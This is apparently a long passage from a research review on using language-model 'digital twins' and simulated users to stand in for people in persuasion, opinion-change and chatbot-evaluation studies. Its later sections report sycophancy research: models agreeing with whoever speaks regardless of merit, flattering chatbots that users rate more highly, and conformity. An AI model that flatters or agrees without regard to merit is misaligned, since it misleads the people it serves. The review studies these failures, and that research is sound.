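Accuracy reported as a percentage of the human ceiling can hide weak prediction of individuals, so readers also need the score of a guess that ignores the person. According to *Mind the Gaps* (2026), digital twins built from the same dataset reached 87.7% of the human ceiling for individual accuracy, but their answers to new questions correlated with the real people's at only about 0.20. When Ahn and colleagues recalculated the 87.7% figure, the twins reached 89.0% of the accuracy with which people reproduced their own answers, but guessing the average of everyone else's answers reached 92.6%.

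Nobody can measure how consistently a person's beliefs change in response to the same argument, because the person can hear it for the first time only once. The nearest substitute is another person who began with similar beliefs and heard a similar case, which is the idea behind the replay error that Moore and colleagues use. This baseline is a low bar, since in the six-person example guessing one person's final stance from another's gives an average error of 1.33, and both A and B do better. A simulator should also beat both the guess that nobody moves and the guess that everyone moves by the average amount.

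### From a matching average to a stand-in

Few researchers want simulated users merely to reproduce a study that already exists. They want to use them where there are no human data, and the usual justification is that the simulated users matched people elsewhere. Hullman and colleagues discuss this strategy under the name "validate-then-simulate". The argument has four premises:

1. On a task for which human data exist, the simulated average matches the human average.
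2. It matches because the model captures what makes people respond.
3. The new task is similar enough for the match to carry over.
4. The researcher's conclusion depends only on what was matched.

Therefore simulated users can stand in for people on the new task.

Matching known human results is often weaker evidence of fidelity than it looks. Hullman and colleagues cite a replication of 156 psychology and management experiments in which models reproduced the direction and significance of up to 81% of the main effects. But the models also produced significant effects in up to 83% of the cases where people had shown none. A test that includes only experiments where people showed an effect can't detect this problem, because a simulator that responds to everything will reproduce most real effects.

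A model's responses may match those of real participants only because it read about the experiment during training and is repeating the result. Hullman and colleagues therefore require that none of the tasks, old or new, appeared in the training data. The makers of the largest models rarely publish that data, so in practice a researcher has to use a model whose training data is public or run experiments newer than the model.

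Researchers can test whether a match carries over to new cases, and the results are discouraging. Ahn and colleagues examined a model trained on 170 social science studies. Its predictions explained 7.6% of the variation left after removing each question's average on those studies, but 0.7% on 40 studies it hadn't seen. An ordinary GPT-4o-mini explained 1.8% on the unseen studies. Training a persuader against simulated users depends even more on a match carrying over, because the validation data will include few of the weaknesses that the training finds.

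Even small errors can mislead if they are related to what the researcher is comparing. Suppose one chatbot moves people 8 points and another moves them 4, while simulated users move 5 and 7. The average is 6 in both cases, but the less persuasive chatbot looks more persuasive when tested on simulated users. In a simulation that Hullman and colleagues cite, labels that were 90% accurate biased a regression estimate by about 30%, and its 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time. To rule out such errors, a researcher would have to know how people respond in the new setting, which would leave little need for simulated users.

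The defence of the strategy is that many uses require less. Ahn and colleagues accept that someone estimating a population average needs only an accurate average, and Hullman and colleagues see value in using simulated participants to choose which experiments to run on people. Both positions are reasonable, but neither supports using simulated results as the final evidence.

Statistical calibration avoids the four premises by collecting some human data on the new task itself. In its simplest form, a researcher runs $N$ simulated users, whose belief updates are $\tilde d_j$, and also $n$ real people, each with a digital twin. The estimate is

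$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\tilde d_j + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(h_i - m_i),$$

the simulated average plus the mean paired difference. If 5,000 simulated users move 12 points on average, and 300 people move 7 while their twins move 11, the corrected estimate is 12 − 4 = 8 points.

The correction removes the bias in the average however inaccurate the twins are, provided the 300 people are a random sample of the population. But how far it reduces the number of people needed depends on how well each twin matches its person. If the twins explain 5% of the variation between people, as GPT-4.1-mini's predictions did for survey answers, 95 people with twins give about as precise an estimate as 100 people without them. Calibration also requires people to go through the persuasion under study, so it can't be used for experiments that are too harmful to run on anyone.

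## Starting opinions and the size of each change of mind

A simulated user that stands in for a particular person has to start from that person's opinion and change it by as much as the person would. Dana, the payroll manager who doubts the merits of a basic income, starts at −1. A model that knows only her age, job and personality has to guess this and may well guess 0. If ten minutes with the chatbot then move the real Dana to 0 and the simulated Dana to +1, the belief update is right but the final stance is one point too high.

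If $h$ is the person's stance, $m$ the simulated user's, and $d$ a belief update, the error in the final stance is the sum of two others:

$$m_{\text{end}}-h_{\text{end}} = (m_{\text{start}}-h_{\text{start}}) + (d_m-d_h).$$

A researcher who compares only final opinions can't tell whether an error came from the simulated user's starting opinion or from how much that opinion changed, unless each simulated user starts with the real opinion of the person it simulates.

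### Twins that start from the real stance

Pohl and colleagues designed their experiment to isolate how much people changed their minds. They recruited 430 people in Britain, of whom 391 finished in time, and asked each for a stance on three topics: universal basic income, deciding football matches by penalty shootout, and weight-loss drugs such as Ozempic. For each topic, participants then read three comments from r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post opinions for others to argue against. Some sets had two comments in favour and one against, some the reverse, and some were more neutral. Afterwards, participants gave their stance again and ranked the three comments by how convincing they were.

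This produced 1,173 human belief updates, and six models simulated each one by acting as the person's digital twin. The prompt contained the person's real starting stance, their familiarity with the topic, their persona and the same three comments. In the results below, the average gap is the mean paired difference in final stance, in steps of the five-point scale.

| Model | Average gap | p-value | Mean absolute error | Agreement on comments (Kendall's tau) |
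|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.12 | < 0.001 | 0.90 | −0.04 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.07 | 0.017 | 0.73 | −0.02 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −0.06 | 0.058 | 0.68 | 0.02 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.06 | 0.082 | 0.74 | −0.02 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | −0.02 | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.00 |
| GPT-5-Mini | 0.01 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.00 |

Pohl and colleagues tested six models, so they required a p-value below 0.0083, which is 5% divided by six. Only Llama 3.3 70B met that threshold, so the other five showed no significant bias in one direction. GPT-5.2 would have failed the usual 5% test.

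The study could also detect fairly small gaps. Its p-values imply a standard error of about 0.03 of a step, so the true average gap for each of the five is probably no more than about 0.12 of a step, or 3 points out of 100. That is a good result for the models, but averaging over three topics and nine packages of comments can hide differences. When Pohl and colleagues split the data by topic and by package, they found differences that had cancelled out in the total.

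The errors for individuals were much larger, between 0.64 and 0.90 of a step. Gemini 3 Flash, the lightweight version in its family, did at least as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and clearly better than GPT-5.2. In additional tests of the Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 families, the error for individuals generally fell as models got larger, but the average bias did not change consistently with size.

As Pohl and colleagues point out, the models' training data may also have included the Reddit comments and other users' reactions to them, which would make the twins look more human than they would on unfamiliar arguments.

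### Frequent small moves and a taste for the middle

The real participants kept their stance far more often than their twins did. When people did move, they tended to move further.

An invented example of ten people and their twins shows the effect. Seven people keep their stance and three move by two steps, so the average size of a change, ignoring direction, is 0.6. Seven twins move by one step and three keep their stance, for an average of 0.7. The two averages are close, but the standard deviation is 0.92 for the people and 0.46 for the twins. In the real data, the twins' changes were also slightly larger than people's on average, and they varied significantly less for all six models.

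Most models also gave the twins too many neutral final stances and too few at either extreme, and the distribution of final stances differed significantly from the human one for every model. This is a serious fault in a test of persuasion because it underrepresents the people with the firmest views. A persuader who talks only to waverers will probably look more effective than one who also talks to people at −2.

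The comment rankings were no better. Kendall's tau between each person's ranking and their twin's averaged close to zero for every model, about what unrelated rankings would give. Part of this may be unavoidable, because people disagreed strongly about which comments were convincing, and another participant's ranking might not have predicted theirs much better. But the models were also much more consistent than people, and each tended to favour the same comments whichever of the 391 participants it was playing.

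Pohl and colleagues suggest that the simulated users change their opinions often because developers train chat models to follow instructions, and a prompt that mentions the option of changing one's mind may work as an instruction to change it. They did not test this explanation.

### When the model has to guess where someone starts

In a further experiment, Pohl and colleagues withheld the real starting stances. The models received only the participants' topic familiarity, demographics and personality, and generated a starting stance before reading the comments. For all six models, these starting stances differed significantly from the human distribution, again with too few at the extremes. When the models updated from them, all six produced final stances with a significant bias.

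The experiment does not establish that a twin with the wrong starting stance also updates badly, because the test compared final stances. By the formula above, a twin that starts one step too high and updates perfectly still ends one step too high. The result does show that a model can't recover a person's opinion on Ozempic from their age, job and personality, and that the update did not correct the mistake.

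The persona details made little difference. Pohl and colleagues removed the demographic details, the personality scores or both from the personas given to Qwen3-32B, Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-5-Mini, but kept the real starting stance. GPT-5-Mini's average gap was 0.011 with the full persona and −0.005 with both removed, while Llama's was 0.118 and 0.129. Qwen3-32B's gap became significant when only the demographics were removed, but not when both were, which looks more like noise than an effect.

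A weakness of this comparison is that it used the average gap, which might not change even if personal details helped the model tell one person from another. A separate analysis of the human data is stronger evidence. Pohl and colleagues found that starting stance, topic, familiarity with the topic and one category of employment predicted how far people changed their minds. Age, gender and all five personality traits had little effect, so the persona contained little that could have helped the model.

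Some models used these details anyway. The personality trait agreeableness predicted the updates of Claude Opus 4.6 and Qwen3-32B, while ethnicity and qualifications predicted those of GPT-5.2. The analysis screened many predictors at once, so one or two of these results may be due to chance. But a simulated user that gives way because its persona is described as agreeable is following a stereotype that did not hold for these participants.

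The researchers deliberately avoided topics so tied to identity that nobody would change their mind. Demographics might matter more for opinions on abortion or a presidential candidate. Even so, one question about the person's opinion on the topic is easy to add and more useful than a page of biographical details.

### Twins that see what their neighbours think

In the experiment by Proma and colleagues, digital twins had no real starting stance and responded to other people's ratings instead of to hand-picked comments. The human data came from an experiment that Proma, Pate and colleagues (2025) describe in *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks*. Around the 2024 American election, 1,265 people rated political statements, two thirds of them false, from 0 (strongly disagree) to 4 (strongly agree). They then saw how others had rated the same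 statement and why, and could change their answer. Some saw three other participants, and some saw two participants and a chatbot that argued for the accurate answer. People moved little: 0.10 of a step towards the truth without the chatbot and 0.35 with it. (One table in the paper has these two labels reversed.)

The twins represented 341 of these people on three statements each, for 1,023 cases per model. Their personas consisted of demographics and the same kind of short personality test that Pohl and colleagues used. Each twin rated each statement, saw the responses its person had seen, and rated it again, starting from its own first answer.

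To measure how closely targets follow their neighbours, Proma and colleagues calculated, for each case, how far the neighbours' average was above or below the target's first rating and how much the target's rating changed, up or down. They define social influence as the Spearman correlation between the two.

| Target | Average first rating (0 to 4) | Social influence |
|---|---|---|
| People | 2.25 | 0.32 |
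| Llama 3.2 3B | 2.06 | 0.55 |
| Llama 3 8B | 2.39 | 0.50 |
| Llama 3 70B | 2.21 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.57 | 0.44 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 3.10 | 0.49 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 2.97 | 0.34 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 1.53 | 0.50 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.86 | −0.02 |
| Qwen3 8B | 1.88 | 0.38 |
| Qwen3 32B | 1.80 | 0.45 |
| gpt-oss 20B | 1.45 | 0.53 |
| gpt-oss 120B | 1.20 | 0.38 |

Eight of the twelve models scored between 0.44 and 0.55, significantly above people. Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3 8B and gpt-oss 120B scored slightly higher than people, but not significantly, and Qwen3 4B's changes were almost unrelated to its neighbours' opinions. In the Gemma, Llama and gpt-oss families the largest or latest model came closest to people, but Qwen3 32B followed its neighbours more than Qwen3 8B did. The test covered only open models, all less capable than the strongest commercial systems.

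A correlation of this kind does not measure step size. If a target always moved a tenth of the way towards its neighbours, the correlation would be 1 even though every step was small. It would be lower for a target that often moved the whole way but sometimes did not move at all. Proma and colleagues also compared the average changes and found that people generally changed their ratings less than the models did. A twin's change was a poor predictor of the change in the person it simulated.

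The twins' wrong starting stances complicate these results. The correlation between twins' and people's first ratings was highest for Llama 3.3 70B, at 0.31. All six reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, began too low on average, perhaps because they identified many of the false statements as false. The neighbours were mostly real participants, with ratings around 2.25, so a gpt-oss 120B twin that began at 1.20 usually had neighbours about one step above it, while the person it simulated had, on average, neighbours at about the same level. Even if the twin had followed the human rule perfectly, its rating would therefore have risen while the person's stayed the same.

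The reasoning models' first ratings were also more spread out than people's, which by itself tends to raise a correlation. But Gemma 3 4B and Llama 3 8B scored 0.49 and 0.50 even though their first ratings were less spread out than people's, so wrong starting opinions can't fully explain the excess conformity.

The wording of the prompt may have contributed, because the twin had to give a short rationale "explaining your update", which presupposes an update. The human participants only had the option to change their answers.

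### A climate campaign that moved only the simulated participants

*AI persuading AI vs AI persuading Humans* reports the largest mismatch. It tested whether chatbots could persuade Americans to use less single-use plastic and behave more sustainably. Participants read a fixed text or chatted for up to five rounds with a chatbot, which adapted to them in one condition but not in another. The messages asked people to imagine their future selves, appealed to their sense of right and wrong, suggested concrete actions, or used whatever approach the model chose.

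Three groups went through the intervention: real people, digital twins with the same demographics and habits, and participants that the researchers' software invented from lists of names, jobs, hobbies and attitudes to climate change. Both simulated groups reported significantly greener attitudes and intentions afterwards, while the real people barely changed. The twins came closer to the real people than the invented participants did, but still exaggerated the effects, at least sixfold for willingness to share information.

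The abstract reports 3,200 participants, but its three groups of 1,200 add up to 3,600. The analysis covers 1,129 people, 1,129 twins and 1,200 invented participants, or 3,458 in total, while the degrees of freedom in the regressions imply 3,398. These discrepancies are far too small to explain the gap between people and simulated participants, but they suggest some carelessness. The size of the analysed sample is the better figure to cite.

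The study also tested the use that developers most often propose for simulated users, which is running a pilot before recruiting real people. The researchers tried messages on 15,000 simulated participants, then showed the selected ones to real people, whose opinions barely changed. It is possible that no message would have changed them much, but the simulation did not indicate this.

### Why the studies disagree about step size

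All three studies found that simulated users are too ready to change their opinions. Two found that they move too much. In the third, by Pohl and colleagues, the simulated twins who moved took smaller steps than the people who moved, but the average change across everyone, ignoring direction, was slightly larger for the twins than for people.

How much this matters depends on whether the messages all push the same way. Suppose one person in ten moves by two steps, and seven twins in ten move by one step. If the comments pull half of the movers up and half down, the average change is zero for both groups, and the twins look unbiased. If every message argues for the same side, the average rises by 0.2 for people and 0.7 for twins, so the twins look 3.5 times as persuadable as people, even though their steps are half as large. Pohl and colleagues showed people a mixture of comments for and against,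 whereas the climate chatbots all argued in one direction.

How readily people change their minds also varies with the topic. The British participants in the 2025 persuasion experiments changed their opinions by more than 9 points on average, while the Americans in the climate study hardly changed theirs. If a model treats almost every message as a reason to adjust its answer, it will overstate persuasion most where people are hardest to persuade. That tendency would fit all three results, but none of the studies tested for it.

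The studies also differed in their simulated users' starting opinions. Twins given the real starting stances of the people they simulated had as much room to change their minds as those people did. Twins that invented their own stances often started with opinions too far from their neighbours'. In the climate study, the software that generated the invented participants balanced supporters and opponents of climate action, so a persuader arguing for one side had many people to convert.

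Differences between models may also matter. Four of Pohl and colleagues' six main models were commercial, the newest from early 2026, while Proma and colleagues tested only open models. Both studies included Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3-32B. The climate study does not name its model. Results for the newest models may differ again. No study changed one of these conditions while holding the rest fixed, so how much each contributes is unknown.

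### Whether errors add up over many rounds

In a simulated social network, the stance a simulated user reports at the end of one round is its starting stance in the next. Pohl and colleagues argue that this makes long simulations unreliable, a problem they call simulation drift. They reason that simulated updates resembled human ones only when they began from real stances, and after a single round the twins' stances already differ from people's, mainly by being too neutral. The next round then starts from slightly less human stances and produces worse updates, which carry over into the round after that. Many simulations start with random stances, so they have this problem from the beginning.

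Pohl and colleagues tested a single round, so the drift is a prediction. It assumes that a wrong starting opinion makes the next update less accurate, but their experiment could not separate this effect from the error in the starting opinion itself. It also assumes that errors grow from round to round, though they could cancel out or fade.

A toy calculation shows when each would happen. Suppose everyone moves towards some position $c$, the person by a fraction $a$ of the remaining distance each round and the twin by a fraction $b$. If $e_t$ is the twin's error after round $t$, then

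$$e_{t+1} = (1-b)\,e_t + (b-a)(c-h_t).$$

If the twin updates at the human rate, $a$ and $b$ are equal and the last term disappears, so an error in the starting stance shrinks every round rather than growing. If the twin moves too fast, the last term adds new error while the person is short of $c$. For example, suppose a person and their twin both start at 40 out of 100, with $c$ at 80, and the person covers 5% of the remaining distance each round while the twin covers 15%. The twin is 4 points off after one round, 7 after two, 13 after five and 16 after ten, after which the gap begins to close. A one-round test would have found only the 4-point gap. The problem could be worse in a simulated network, since $c$ depends on simulated neighbours, who have errors of their own.

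By this reasoning, the greater danger in a long simulation is that every update is slightly too large, and starting from real stances does not prevent this. Existing experiments provide only partial evidence. Proma and colleagues had data from three rounds per person but treated each round as a separate case, partly to keep prompts short and partly to stop an error in one round from spreading to the next.

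The benchmark *DEBATE* (Chuang, Tu and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to a test. It used 697 groups of four Americans. Each member privately rated a statement on a six-point scale, discussed it with the other three one at a time, and rated it again. The researchers gave each person's digital twin that person's opening opinion and the reasons for it, then simulated the discussion in two ways. The twins read either what the real participants had written up to that point or what the simulated participants had written. Comparing the two shows how much less faithful a simulation becomes when it runs on its own output.

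Groups of ordinary prompted twins started from real opening opinions but ended up much closer together than the human groups did. Further training on the human conversations reduced the difference for three small open models but did not remove it. Real starting opinions are therefore not enough to keep a simulated discussion realistic for even three rounds. It is harder to tell whether errors compounded, because the same outcome would follow if each update were too large.

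*Simulating Online Social Media Conversations on Controversial Topics Using AI Agents* (2025) compares simulated users with a standard mathematical model of opinion change. On nuclear energy, simulated supporters of two political coalitions shifted sharply towards neutrality, while the mathematical model had them adjust gradually. This fits the idea that simulated users change their opinions in steps that are too large, but it is not direct evidence of how they compare with people, who may not follow the mathematical model either.

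Simulated people's stances can change even when nobody is trying to influence them. In *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics*, Djurdjevac Conrad, Pokutta and Schütte (2026) gave ten simulated people starting stances between −1 and 1 on subsidies for electric vehicles, then had them answer the same six questions in each of 20 rounds. In a control condition, they saw only their own recent answers. The standard deviation of their stances began at 0.47. It rose to 0.60 with GPT-4.1 and fell to 0.14 with Claude Opus 5.

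When the simulated people discussed the subject, Claude Opus 5's groups finished at 0.16, almost exactly where they had finished without discussion. Without the control, a researcher would have concluded that the discussion caused the agreement. Firmer personas helped. In all five models tested with strongly committed personas and no discussion, every simulated person stayed on its assigned side for 20 rounds. No human group answered the questions 20 times, so the size of the error is unknown, but it would be surprising if people lost most of their disagreement just by filling in the same questionnaire repeatedly.

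## Agreeableness and inflated ratings

Simulated users tend to change their opinions too readily. A common explanation is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with whoever is speaking to it, regardless of merit. Most research on sycophancy concerns chatbots that endorse their users' opinions. When a model plays the user, sycophancy leads it to agree with the chatbot that is trying to persuade it.

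### Four reasons to agree

Suppose the simulated Dana reads an argument for a basic income and moves from −1 to 0. The change may be sycophancy, or the argument may be good enough that it would have moved the real Dana too. If several neighbours made the argument, the number of neighbours may have influenced the model more than their reasons did. Or the model may only be writing pleasant replies, as its developers trained it to do, and would still give −1 if someone asked for Dana's stance separately. To tell these explanations apart, a researcher has to vary one factor at a time.

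| Explanation | What the researcher changes | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | The side the persuader takes | Copies of Dana agree with either side, even without reasons |
| A good argument | The reasons, with side and length fixed | The belief update shrinks when the reasons go |
| Conformity to a majority | The number of people who hold the view | The update grows with the number |
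| Cooperative role-play | The instruction about manner, such as friendly or combative | Dana's remarks change but her stance does not |

The opposite-arguments test for sycophancy gives one copy of a simulated user the case for a policy and another copy the case against it. Both copies may agree with what they heard without being sycophantic, because an undecided person who heard only one side might reasonably lean towards it. The researcher therefore repeats the test with messages that contain no reasons, such as "I really think we should do this".

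If $u_{\text{for}}$ and $u_{\text{against}}$ are the belief updates of the two copies, their average movement towards the speaker is

$$S = \frac{u_{\text{for}} - u_{\text{against}}}{2}.$$

Suppose the updates are +0.9 and −0.7 with full arguments, and +0.7 and −0.5 with bare assertions. Then $S$ is 0.8 for the arguments and 0.6 for the assertions, so the assertions alone produce three quarters of the movement towards the speaker. People also give some weight to a bare assertion, so human participants have to go through the same conditions. The average of the two updates, +0.1 in both conditions, is the movement that happens whichever side the persuader takes. It would reveal, for example, a drift towards what the model treats as accurate.

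One benchmark used in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) applies the same idea to moral advice. It pairs stories that describe the same quarrel from opposite sides and measures how often a model tells both parties that they did nothing wrong.

Reversing the statement instead of the argument tests for a different tendency, agreeing with whatever statement is presented. In Pohl and colleagues' basic-income results, Gemini 3 Flash did the opposite. On average, it moved about a quarter of a step towards disagreeing with whichever statement it had to rate, while people hardly moved.

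### Answers that change when nobody argues

A model may change its answer just because someone asks again, so tests for conformity need a further control. Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, gave five copies of GPT-4o multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge, and kept 1,040 on which the copies disagreed. Each copy then answered again in three separate conditions, in which it reconsidered alone, saw the other copies' answers, or saw their answers and reasoning.

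The copies changed 37% of their answers with no information about the others, 47% after seeing the others' answers, and 51% after also seeing the reasoning. Without the first condition, researchers would have attributed all of the 47% to social influence.

Hao and colleagues count a change as strict conformity only if the copy kept its answer when it reconsidered alone but adopted another copy's answer after seeing it. Of the 3,277 answers that copies kept when reconsidering alone, 960 (29.3%) changed in this way. Even this rate may be too high, because some of the 960 might have changed if the copies had reconsidered alone a second time. The simple difference between the first two conditions, about 10 points, is a more cautious estimate of the effect of seeing other copies' answers.

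The wording of the request matters too. On another set of questions, GPQA-Diamond, GPT-4o changed 8.8% of its answers when asked to answer again and 16.7% when asked to reconsider. This supports the suspicion that prompts like the one Proma and colleagues used, which asked twins to explain their "update", produce some of the change they are supposed to measure. The effect also varies widely between models. When they reconsidered MMLU-Pro questions alone, DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 12% of its answers and Qwen3-Plus 74%, so we can infer little about one model from a control run on another.

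Following the others was not clearly a mistake, since 349 of the 960 changes corrected an error and 295 introduced one. The rest replaced one wrong answer with another. In a further experiment that controlled how many of four peers were right, accuracy was 14% with one correct peer, 61% with two and 89% with three. Conforming to the number of peers who agree would produce this pattern, but so would sensible judgment if the peers were as well informed as the respondent.

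These copies answered factual questions as themselves, with no persona, so the rates don't carry over to simulated users with opinions. The control can still be used with such users, and Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues ran an equivalent one by asking simulated people the same questions for 20 rounds without any discussion.

### Agreement in words and changes of position

The tone of a conversation can change how much a model says it agrees with an argument without much changing its stance. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, Qian (2026) had groups of two or three models discuss 50 survey questions on political and social issues. The models included three versions of GPT-5.6 and two open models, Qwen3.8-27B and Inkling. At each turn, the model received an instruction to be friendly, neutral or hostile. It wrote a reply, labelled how far it agreed with the argument it was answering,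 and gave its current answer to the survey question.

Depending on the group, models reported strong agreement in 71% to 96% of friendly replies but in only 10% to 19% of hostile ones. But in two-member groups they switched answers in only about 5% of turns, and in every kind of group more than 90% of final answers matched the initial ones. A researcher who measured persuasion by counting agreeable replies would therefore mostly have measured the effect of instructing the models to be friendly or hostile.

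In one situation, stated agreement did predict a change of answer. When a model strongly agreed with a partner who had just mildly disagreed with it, it switched its answer every time in two of the three kinds of two-member group and 55% of the time in the third. Such agreement is a better signal of a changed answer than the overall number of agreeable remarks.

Qian also ran a version of the test for good arguments. The two open models rated how far they endorsed their own earlier statement after reading either a partner's objection or neutral filler of the same length. Both endorsed it less after the objection, and the difference was larger for Qwen3.8-27B than for Inkling. After an objection, Qwen3.8-27B's most likely rating dropped from complete to partial agreement in 46 of 55 cases, although its answer to the survey question stayed the same. A measure with only a few answer options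 would have missed this softening.

The models in these debates rarely changed position, which seems to contradict the experiments in which simulated users changed position too readily. The results may differ because Pohl and colleagues assigned the models other people's stances, while these models defended answers they had generated themselves. Copies of the same model also probably had little to disagree about. No people took part, so the debates don't show how much change would have been realistic.

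In *Beyond One-Way Influence*, Jiang, Guo and colleagues asked each of 266 Americans for an opinion on one of 50 controversial topics. GPT-4o, instructed to take the opposite side, then debated some of them for at least ten minutes. A control group instead read a statement against their own view and could search the web. Afterwards the researchers asked both the people and the model for their stances and converted the answers to a five-point scale.

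People who debated the chatbot changed their stance by 0.12 steps more than the control group, a difference that was not statistically significant. The model ended 1.2 steps away from the side it had been defending, and 1.5 steps when it had personal information about the participant. The gap between the participant and the model narrowed in 133 of 166 debates, and in 89 of those the model moved more than the participant.

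The human result is weaker than it looks because the control group also read an opposing argument. Its members changed their answers by 0.75 of a step on average, counting movement in either direction. The comparison therefore shows that a debate changed answers little more than reading did. The standard error was 0.17, so an extra effect of almost half a step is still possible.

The model's changes in stance matter for simulated users, because a model told to defend a stance is in much the same position as one told to play a person who holds it. These changes may have been sycophancy, but on average the model moved towards neutral rather than to the user's side, and a chat model may return to a balanced answer after any long conversation. To separate these explanations, the researchers would have needed a condition in which the model discussed something else for ten minutes before stating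 its stance. Participants didn't see the model as especially sycophantic, rating it about 4.5 on a nine-point scale of over-agreeableness.

### Polite but corrective

Simulated users' messages are usually far more agreeable than people's. In the comparison by Kirk and colleagues, a model scored user messages for sycophancy from 1 to 10. People averaged 1.18, and nine in ten had the lowest possible score, while GPT-4o's simulated users averaged 3.41. When a person became more sycophantic, the chatbot tended to do the same in its next message, and the reverse held too. But when a simulated user became more sycophantic, the chatbot became slightly less so. A simulated test might therefore miss mutual flattery that builds up with real users.

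Zhou and colleagues found a similar pattern in customer service. By their word counts, 49% of GPT-4o's messages were polite, compared with 15% of people's. GPT-4o also switched to another approach about twice as often as people did, rather than accusing the agent of incompetence. The agent completed 63.6% of tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulated users, who made its work easier by being patient and giving complete information.

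Newer evidence complicates the view that simulated users complain too little. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) had several models write the user's next message in real ChatGPT conversations where the assistant had clearly challenged or endorsed one of the user's beliefs. A judge model recorded pushback whenever the user doubted or disputed the assistant's reply or insisted on their own position.

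| Who wrote the next message | Pushback after a challenge | Pushback after an endorsement |
|---|---|---|
| Real users | 20.5% | 8.2% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 27.1% | 27.1% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 33.8% | 25.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 43.4% | 23.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 50.0% | 33.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.5% | 7.1% |

Only Haiku pushed back less than people did. (The Claude models wrote replies for 200 conversations and the others for about 1,800, and the real users' rates differed slightly between the samples.) Luna pushed back as often when the assistant agreed with it as when the assistant disagreed, which would be strange for a person.

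This seems to be because Luna was checking facts. After the assistant endorsed a claim, Luna pushed back 16% of the time when a judge model considered the claim correct and 58% of the time when the judge considered it wrong. Real users did so 7% and 12% of the time. In one conversation, the user argued that nothing ever falls into a black hole, and the assistant agreed. The real user then repeated the argument, but Luna, playing that user, explained why it was mistaken.

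When challenged, Luna also claimed that the assistant had misread the request in 21% of cases, compared with 6% for people. A check of 40 such messages suggested that in about half of them Luna was really insisting on its position. Accounting for this would shrink the difference from real users but not eliminate it.

The exact rates are uncertain. The judge, GPT-6.1 Sol, was one of the models under test, and it detected fewer than half of a separate set of human disagreements. The conversations were also selected for clear challenges and endorsements, not assigned at random. But the differences between simulated users are large, so a developer can't assume a chatbot has met realistic resistance just because its simulated users sometimes argue.

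Together, these studies suggest that a simulated user can be both too polite and too ready to correct. Its politeness comes from the model's training as an assistant, while its objections depend on the model's knowledge. Many dissatisfied people leave a conversation, but simulated users rarely do. In one of Huang's samples, Luna chose not to reply only 3.5% of the time.

### Are simulated ratings too high?

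In the most direct comparison, Zhou and colleagues had people complete 165 customer-service tasks and rate the agent, then had models rate the same conversations. GPT-5.1 rated the agent 1.11 points higher than people did on seeming human and 0.83 points higher on willingness to use it again, which are large differences on scales with three to five options. But it was slightly stricter, by 0.15 points, about whether the agent had completed the task. Zhou and colleagues examined this model most closely and report that the others generally behaved similarly.

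These simulated ratings were too high for the experience and slightly too low for the outcome. This may be because a model that reads a transcript can check what happened but doesn't get tired of waiting or repeating itself. The people had taken part in the conversations, though, while the models only rated them.

Simulated users gave lower ratings than people in one shopping study. In *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI*, Sun, Lu and colleagues (2025) had 40 people shop with Rufus, Amazon's chatbot, then had digital twins based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet do the same tasks. On a five-point scale, people rated their satisfaction with what they chose at 4.5 on average, and the twins rated theirs at 3.97. One passage of the paper describes the twins as more positive than people, which contradicts these averages. The twins did sound more positive in their written comments. They praised Rufus's efficiency and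 rarely mentioned frustration, while one real shopper complained that it kept showing clothes for the wrong gender. The twins and the people chose the same product only about 1% of the time, so they were almost always rating different products.

Simulated ratings are therefore not always too high. The evidence for inflation is strongest for ratings of how pleasant and natural a service conversation felt, and a correction that works for those ratings could make ratings of purchase satisfaction less accurate.

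Matching each person's rating is harder than matching an average. In *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026), a study of personalised research assistants, four judge models received the same background material as the users and examples of how to judge, but they predicted whether users liked an output no better than always guessing the most common answer.

Human ratings can also disagree with automatic checks of task success. In *GAUGE* (2026), a panel of three people rated 40 conversations as satisfactory, but an automatic check found that the agent had failed the task in 23 of them. Zhou's team found that, of the conversations the benchmark's check marked as failures, users considered 71% successful. Some of those checks may have been too strict, but a simulated user that reproduced human ratings perfectly would still be a poor judge of whether the agent had completed the task.

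### Whether flattery earns the same reward

For training a chatbot, or choosing between two, the level of the ratings matters less than how they respond to the chatbot's behaviour. Suppose people give a plain answer 6 out of 10 and a flattering version 6.5. One simulated user gives them 8 and 8.5. Its ratings are two points too high, but it rewards flattery by the right amount. Another gives 6 and 7.5. It is accurate about the plain answer but rewards flattery three times as much as people do. (Users deliberately written to reward manipulation are a more extreme case.)

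People tend to reward agreement. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated sycophantic answers about 9% higher in quality, whether they imagined a situation or chatted live. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people tried a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one, compared with the third expected by chance. Participants were more likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice.

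Too much flattery can lower ratings. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) tested answers that ranged from critical to extremely flattering. People's ratings rose as the answers became moderately supportive, then fell in most conditions as the answers became sycophantic. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), people seemed to welcome enthusiasm but found excessive deference off-putting.

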